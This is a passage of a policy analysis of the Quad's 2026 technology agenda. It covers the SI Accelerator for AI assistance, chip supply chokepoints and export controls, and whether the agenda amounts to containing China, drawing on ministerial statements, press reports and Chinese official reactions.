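Jaishankar called technology the "comparatively underwhelming" part of the New Delhi meeting and judged that Pax Silica "appears to have subsumed" technology cooperation among small groups such as the Quad. He thinks the four countries want different things from AI. The United States wants to compete and deregulate, India to put the technology to use, and Japan to build on its industrial strengths, while Australia concentrates on niches such as quantum technology. He also thinks they often prefer to work in pairs.

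The New Delhi documents support his view. The ministers mentioned semiconductors only in the passage on Pax Silica, and the fact sheet lists no chip projects and only one AI project, AI-ENGAGE. Moving chip policy to a group that includes a major chipmaker also makes sense.

Five months later, however, the ministers announced an AI programme and a chip supply project under the Quad's name, so "subsumed" now seems too strong. The Quad might help other countries in the region get AI and telecoms, while Pax Silica coordinates supply among its members. The governments have not announced such a division, and the Quad's new chip supply project would not fit it.

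### Atlanta and the SI Accelerator

The four ministers announced the new projects on 31 October 2026 in Atlanta, where they met alongside a G20 gathering. *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (Jha, 2026) reports that they said they intend to provide more than $85 million in technical and financial assistance to widen access to trusted AI in the Indo-Pacific. Part of this is to go through a new Quad "SI Accelerator", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's term for AI.

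This is a lot of money by the Quad's standards, over 13 times the total for AI-ENGAGE. It could pay for training, technical advice and a good deal of rented computing time, but it would cover only a small part of the cost of a large AI data centre, especially if many countries share the money.

The ministers left most of the practical questions open. Jha notes that they did not give each country's contribution or explain how they would distribute the assistance. They also do not seem to have published:

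- which countries can apply, and to whom;
- whether the money is new or comes from existing aid programmes;
- how much of it consists of grants and how much of loans;
- whose AI models and chips count as "trusted".

The last point could matter most to a recipient. A health ministry in a poorer country might want help running a free Chinese model on its own computers. If "trusted" means that the supplier must come from a Quad or Pax Silica country, the ministry would have to choose a different model, and the programme would also promote American companies' exports.

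The second new project is an effort to find chokepoints in chip and AI supply chains before they cause disruption. A chokepoint is a step that depends on very few suppliers. The Quad had mapped chip supply before, but it is now adding AI hardware, which has some bottlenecks of its own. An advanced AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory, and three companies make nearly all of it. Finding such bottlenecks is fairly easy because the industry already knows most of them. It is much harder to get companies to share figures on stocks and orders, or to pay for a second supplier that may sit idle in normal times. The ministers announced the search but no measures for sharing data or funding second suppliers.

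On telecoms, the ministers agreed to choose priority countries for cooperation on 5G, 6G and Open RAN and to build a "pipeline" of 5G projects ready for funding. They will also explore AI-enabled radio access networks, in which AI software helps run cell sites, for example by shifting capacity to a crowded area or switching off equipment at night to save power. The ministers did not name any countries or funding amounts.

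Shalal (2026) reported in *Indo-Pacific Quad ministers work on supply chains, denounce arbitrary export restrictions* that the ministers again criticised "arbitrary export restrictions" without naming China. China was at the G20 meeting in the same city.

### The Manila summit

Trump attended his first Quad leaders' summit in Manila on 17 November 2026. In the joint press release from the Prime Minister of Australia, the leaders "affirm the importance" of the accelerator. They say it is meant to coordinate and fund access to trusted AI, AI deployment and technical assistance across the Indo-Pacific. This goes slightly further than the ministers' announcement by including coordination among the four donors, but the leaders added no amount, start date or responsible agency.

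*Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the group was spending more than $85 million, whereas the ministers had said only that they intended to provide it. He also said he wanted the future of AI to be "dominated by nations that share our values and our common interests".

The press release uses "Super Intelligence" throughout, with a footnote explaining that in Australia, India and Japan the term refers to "artificial intelligence". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that is far better than people at nearly every mental task, so without the footnote the leaders would seem to be promising to spread such systems around the region. Under the footnote's definition, the accelerator can cover a crop-advice chatbot or a translation service. Washington can also keep its preferred term without the other three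 adopting it at home.

The release does not name semiconductors, critical minerals or Pax Silica. The leaders wrote only that they were "securing critical supply chains" and had "grave concerns" about export restrictions. The release is barely a page long, so the omission does not prove that they dropped the chokepoint effort, and Trump did talk about mineral deals in his remarks. But the leaders did mention patrol aircraft and electricity cables, which suggests that chips were not among their top priorities.

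The day after the summit, Dasgupta (2026) reported in *'The Quad isn't out of the woods'* that experts found the plans on critical minerals and AI vague. The four governments do not seem to have published a breakdown of the $85 million since then.

### From human rights to trusted technology

The governments' language has changed a good deal since the 2021 Principles, which invoked "shared democratic values" and "universal human rights" and called for technology to be compatible with privacy. In New Delhi in 2026, the governments began the technology section of their joint statement with "trusted collaboration", which they valued because it helps to "protect security interests, strengthen supply chains" and keep their economies competitive. They called economic security "fundamental". Neither that statement nor the Manila press release contains the words "human rights" or "privacy".

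Some of this shift comes from the type of document, since the Principles were a statement of values and the 2026 texts report on meetings about many subjects. The ministers in New Delhi still called their countries "four leading democracies", and the 2021 Principles already covered supply chains and secure suppliers. But the shift fits what the Quad now funds. Jaishankar sees the same movement across the agenda, from public goods for the region towards more overt national security aims.

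At Wilmington in 2024 the leaders supported "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. That phrase describes how a system should behave, which an engineer can at least try to test. "Trusted", the word that replaced "trustworthy", can mean simply that a government is comfortable with the supplier. A country that receives an AI system through the accelerator could not tell from the Manila text whether anyone had checked the system for safety or bias.

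## Is the technology agenda an effort to contain China?

The four governments have not said whose technology they would not count as "trusted", but Chinese officials have treated the Quad as a project aimed at China since its leaders first met. Containment here means limiting a rival state's power by restricting its access to technology, its markets or its influence over standards. The Quad's own projects have done little of this so far. The United States does a good deal of it, but mostly through its own export controls. Some of the Quad's newer plans could shut out Chinese companies, depending on how the members carry them out.

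### The case that China is the target

The Hindu reported that in March 2021 Zhao Lijian, then a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, urged "certain countries" to drop their "Cold-War mentality" and stop forming "closed and exclusive small circles", and that in September he said such a group was "doomed to fail". After the Wilmington summit in 2024, ministry spokesperson Lin Jian called the Quad "a tool the US uses to contain China and perpetuate US hegemony", according to China Daily's *FM spokesperson on global relations* (2024). In May 2026 Mao Ning, another spokesperson, was still objecting to "small circles" and "bloc confrontation", CGTN (2026) reported.

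These officials objected to the Quad as a whole and said little about chips or AI. Lin was answering a question about President Biden's remark at the summit that China was testing the United States and its allies, and Mao was answering one about maritime monitoring. The ministry came closer to the technology agenda in February 2026, when it opposed "exclusive blocs" in critical minerals. But Global Times' *China opposes setting 'exclusive blocs' that undermine global trade order* (2026) shows that the ministry was objecting to a separate American plan for a minerals trading bloc.

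The fullest version of the charge about technology comes from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Its editorial *'The Quad is not an anti-China coalition'* (2 November 2026) proposes to judge the Quad by what it does. It would call the Quad a tool of containment if the group used supply chain security "as a pretext to exclude Chinese industries" and restricted China's access to technology.

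The Quad's own texts give considerable support to the claim that its technology agenda is an effort to contain China. In Atlanta, the foreign ministers complained about export restrictions and "non-market policies and practices" that create overcapacity, meaning factories that produce more than the market can absorb. They did not name China, but Jacob (2026) points out in *Quad sharpens economic, maritime strategy amid growing concerns over China's influence* that it dominates several of the industries in question. Their aim of relying less on single suppliers also points to China. At his press conference that day, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio all but confirmed the target, saying that the behaviours that worry the Quad "are coming repetitively from one country" (South China Morning Post, *Quad not 'anti-China', says Rubio*, 2026).

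Trump said in Manila that he wanted AI to be "dominated by nations that share our values", which goes further than any of the joint texts. He presumably does not want China to catch up.

Outside observers have also long seen China as the target. A 2021 academic commentary in The Conversation called it "an open secret" that the Quad existed primarily to counter China. Sameer Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy institute, said before the Manila summit that Washington still valued the group as a way "to compete against Chinese influence and power", according to *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry*. Some supporters use Beijing's word, "contain", themselves. Deshpande (2026), in *China’s QUAD unease tied to South China Sea insecurities*, writes approvingly that a strong Quad "helps contain China's expansionism", although that article is about maritime disputes.

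### How the four governments answer

"It is not an anti-China or anti-anybody coalition," Rubio said in Atlanta. He said the Quad was concerned with behaviours and activities. This is a weak denial if one country is responsible for most of them, but the distinction still matters because a government that objects to China's export restrictions, rather than to its growth, can stop objecting when China lifts them.

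The members also say they are protecting themselves and giving the region more choice. Trump told the other leaders that their mineral deals should ensure that none of them was "vulnerable to coercion by any single foreign supplier". They have reason to worry, because China cut rare earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, and from 2020 it put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. A second supplier would have made the rare earth cut much less painful for Japan. However, giving countries a choice of suppliers is a different aim from having one group of nations dominate AI, and Trump's remark makes the other members' case harder to believe.

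The four governments also differ in how openly they oppose China. The United States talks most about winning. Japan is closest to the United States on economic coercion. Its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, brought up export restrictions and overcapacity at the G20 meeting in Atlanta, and Global Times singled out Japan as the member that "warrants particular vigilance".

Australia has spent several years repairing its trade with China and does not want to lose it again. Foreign Minister Penny Wong told her Chinese counterpart in July 2026 that Australia would "cooperate where we can", a line she has often used. Wong (2026) says in *Opening Remarks, Meeting with China's Foreign Minister Wang Yi* that it was their twelfth meeting as foreign ministers. The next day, she was with the other Quad ministers in the same city.

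India is the Quad member most careful about language. *China in mind, Quad raps bid to undermine regional peace* (Rana, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Narendra Modi, in Manila, called the Quad a "constructive and trusted partnership" and talked of providing "trusted solutions" to the region. Japan and Australia have defence treaties with the United States, but India has none and has avoided military alliances since independence. This policy, which Indian officials call "strategic autonomy", lets India buy Russian weapons and oil and take part in groups such as BRICS, to which China also belongs. India also has a long disputed land border with China, where soldiers from both sides died in a clash in 2020. If India called the Quad an alliance, it could provoke China there without getting any promise of American help. India's recent quarrels with Washington over tariffs, oil sanctions and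 visas are another reason not to depend on the United States.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, uses these differences to argue that the four countries cannot form a united economic front against China. It has an obvious interest in encouraging such splits, but its description of India and Australia is broadly accurate.

### Export controls are national

American export controls do more than any other measures to restrict China's technology. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and many of the tools used to make advanced chips. Japan followed in July 2023 with licence requirements for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, after talks with the United States and the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML. India and Australia played no comparable role.

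Under a licence requirement, a company that wants to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese buyer must apply to its own government, which can refuse. The Quad has no office to receive such applications, and its members have announced no common list of controlled goods. In the 2021 Principles, the leaders went no further than saying that illicit technology transfer "should be addressed". The United States can also loosen its controls without asking its partners, as Trump did in December 2025 when he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to approved Chinese customers.

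The AI diffusion rule shows how little the Quad has shaped these controls. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to decide which countries could buy large numbers of advanced AI chips, and sorted them into three groups:

- Japan, Australia and 16 other close partners could buy chips with few limits;
- India was among the many countries that faced a national cap, with exceptions for companies or governments that met extra conditions;
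- China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained almost entirely cut off.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply with most of it. The rule was partly meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, which supports the charge that Washington wants to hold China back in AI. But it would also have limited chip sales to one of Washington's three Quad partners, and it was issued less than four months after the Quad leaders met in Wilmington. The administration that issued it therefore probably did not see the Quad as its bloc for containing China in AI.

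### Does building other suppliers count as containment?

Suppose a Japanese motor company buys all its magnets from China, and then a new Australian refinery and an Indian magnet plant let it buy half of them elsewhere. China keeps its factories, know-how and other customers, but it loses some sales and much of its power to stop production in Japan by refusing an export licence. If this is containment, then so is almost any successful attempt to compete with a dominant seller. It seems better to reserve the word for measures that stop China from buying, selling or taking part.

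By that standard, most of the Quad's technology projects are not containment. The AI-ENGAGE programme's agricultural research takes nothing away from China. The 2023 standards principles favour open committees that include Chinese engineers, although the four governments may coordinate their positions beforehand. Palau's new mobile network uses Finnish equipment, so a Chinese competitor may have lost a sale, but Palau's market is tiny.

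Three of the newer plans could become more restrictive. The governments could use the stronger review powers planned in the minerals Framework to block Chinese buyers. The joint price measures they are studying might include tariffs on cheap Chinese metals. And the SI Accelerator could exclude Chinese models and chips, depending on what counts as "trusted". The members have not published rules for any of the three, so it is too early to say how restrictive the plans will be.

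Global Times objects to building separate supply chains even without such rules. It says that China earned its position in minerals processing through years of competition, and that "exclusive cliques" will raise costs for businesses and will not "magically create alternative capabilities". Competition is only part of the explanation, because Chinese state support also did a lot to build that position. The newspaper is right about the costs, since a second refinery is expensive and its metal may never be as cheap as China's. But the Quad countries' taxpayers and companies would pay most of those costs, as a form of insurance. If the alternatives do fail, the Quad will not have contained China.

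### Research and investment ties with China

For much of the 2010s, AI researchers and investors in the four countries had closer ties to China than to most of their Quad partners, according to *Quad AI*, published in 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET measured research ties by counting AI papers from 2010 to 2020 with authors in more than one country, and investment ties by the number and value of transactions involving AI companies from 2010 to 2021.

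Researchers in the four countries produced nearly 650,000 AI papers over the period, more than the European Union and Southeast Asia combined. But their collaboration with one another mostly involved the United States. American researchers co-wrote at least 19 per cent of the international AI papers from each of the other three countries. Australia, India and Japan each wrote no more than 4 per cent of their international AI papers with either of the other two.

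China was the top research partner of the United States, with more joint papers than Australia, India and Japan combined, and the second-largest partner of each of those three. AI investment activity was far greater between the United States and China than between the United States and any other Quad member, and Australia, India and Japan each had more of it with China than with one another. Chinese deals in American AI companies had fallen since 2017, but American investment in Chinese AI companies rose in 2021.

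A count of papers does not show which ones mattered, and ties between researchers are weak evidence of what governments want. CSET itself hoped the Quad could offer an alternative to China's "techno-authoritarian model" and reduce dependence on Chinese technology and markets. Still, the figures show how much the members would have had to give up to isolate China.

They also predate the 2022 chip controls, the boom in generative AI and the American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies that took effect in January 2025, so the investment ties in particular may be very different now. Each of the six AI-ENGAGE projects brings together at least two of Australia, India and Japan, which is a small change since then in the direction CSET recommended.

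### Too thin to contain anyone?

Other critics think the Quad does too little to worry Beijing. After the Manila summit, Dasgupta cited experts who saw risks in the vague plans on minerals and AI, Trump's transactional style, and each member's own trade with China. The Contingency Network's lack of visible results also supports their view.

The members can reply that a loose group still helps. In Atlanta, Rubio claimed "really good momentum," although his examples were maritime security and disaster response. The minerals projects that two or three members already run together might be a better example.

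This criticism does not fully answer China's charge, because a government can intend to contain a rival and do it badly. But it makes the charge less important for technology, since Global Times cannot easily argue both that the Quad is a serious tool of containment and that its members are too divided to act together. Beijing may care more about the Quad's naval side, where the members have real capabilities. In Manila they announced plans for the first joint exercise of their maritime patrol aircraft in 2027.

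### Southeast Asia and the pressure to choose

Many governments in Southeast Asia trade heavily with China, want American investment and military ties, and would rather not choose between the two countries. The Quad's ministers and leaders try to reassure them by declaring support for "ASEAN centrality", the idea that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations should remain at the centre of regional diplomacy. They did so in July 2026 and again at the Manila summit.

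The region does not have a single view of the Quad. The Philippine foreign ministry's *DFA Statement on the Joint Statement of the Quad Foreign Ministers Meeting* (2025) welcomed the ministers' criticism of coercion in the South China Sea. But the Philippines has its own maritime dispute with China there, and the statement was not about technology, so it does not show that Indonesia or Malaysia would welcome the Quad's work on AI or telecoms.

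On AI, the pressure to choose comes more from Washington than from the Quad. Just before Trump arrived in Manila, the Commerce Department announced that data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia would need a licence to buy advanced American AI chips, a measure meant to tighten China's access to them. That same week, the United States promised to widen access to trusted AI across the Indo-Pacific, even though the licence rule made the necessary chips harder to buy in four of the region's main economies. Trump also said that the Philippines and Malaysia had agreed to use American technology for their cloud infrastructure, according to IANS's *Trump puts limits on Quad AI plan* (2026).

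The accelerator could still ease this pressure if recipients were free to choose their own models. If the members pay only for approved suppliers, governments in the region may reasonably see the money as an invitation to take sides. They can turn the money down, but the poorest may find that difficult.

### Manila and the talks with China

Trump negotiated with China about AI throughout the autumn of 2026. After he met President Xi Jinping in September, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By 2 October he was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and had instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies.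 On 19 November, two days after the Quad summit, he met Xi again in Shenzhen and said afterwards that they had agreed to work together on safeguards, but he gave no details.

Experts disagree about why the Quad met before Trump's talks with Xi. Lalwani saw the timing as a reminder to Beijing that the United States still wanted to compete through the group. Edgard Kagan, a former US ambassador to Malaysia, told SCMP that it was less a signal to China than a way to "strengthen our hand". Kagan's explanation fits Trump's behaviour better, because Trump went straight on to make a deal with Xi, though a vague one. American policy may also have no single aim, since The Star's *Trump eyes China after brief Manila stop, seeking chemistry with Xi* (2026) reported a rift over China within Trump's cabinet.

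Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump described the accelerator as "aligning our four countries to develop superintelligence", although the Manila press release promises only access, deployment and technical assistance. He then said that American participation would be limited and that he wanted the technology developed in the United States. He also said "Whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins", and ranked the United States first in AI and China second, with no other country close.

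Events in Manila and Shenzhen suggest that Trump mainly wants an American lead, over his partners as well as over China. He seems willing to use the Quad to spread American technology and to work with Xi on dangers that both countries face. The chip controls show that holding China back is part of this policy, but he does not seem to want to share the most advanced work with the Quad to do so. He also threatened a substantial tax on American companies that build data centres abroad, though he had not yet discussed the idea with his staff and it may come to nothing. The tax would raise the cost of infrastructure that many countries in the Indo-Pacific need to use AI.
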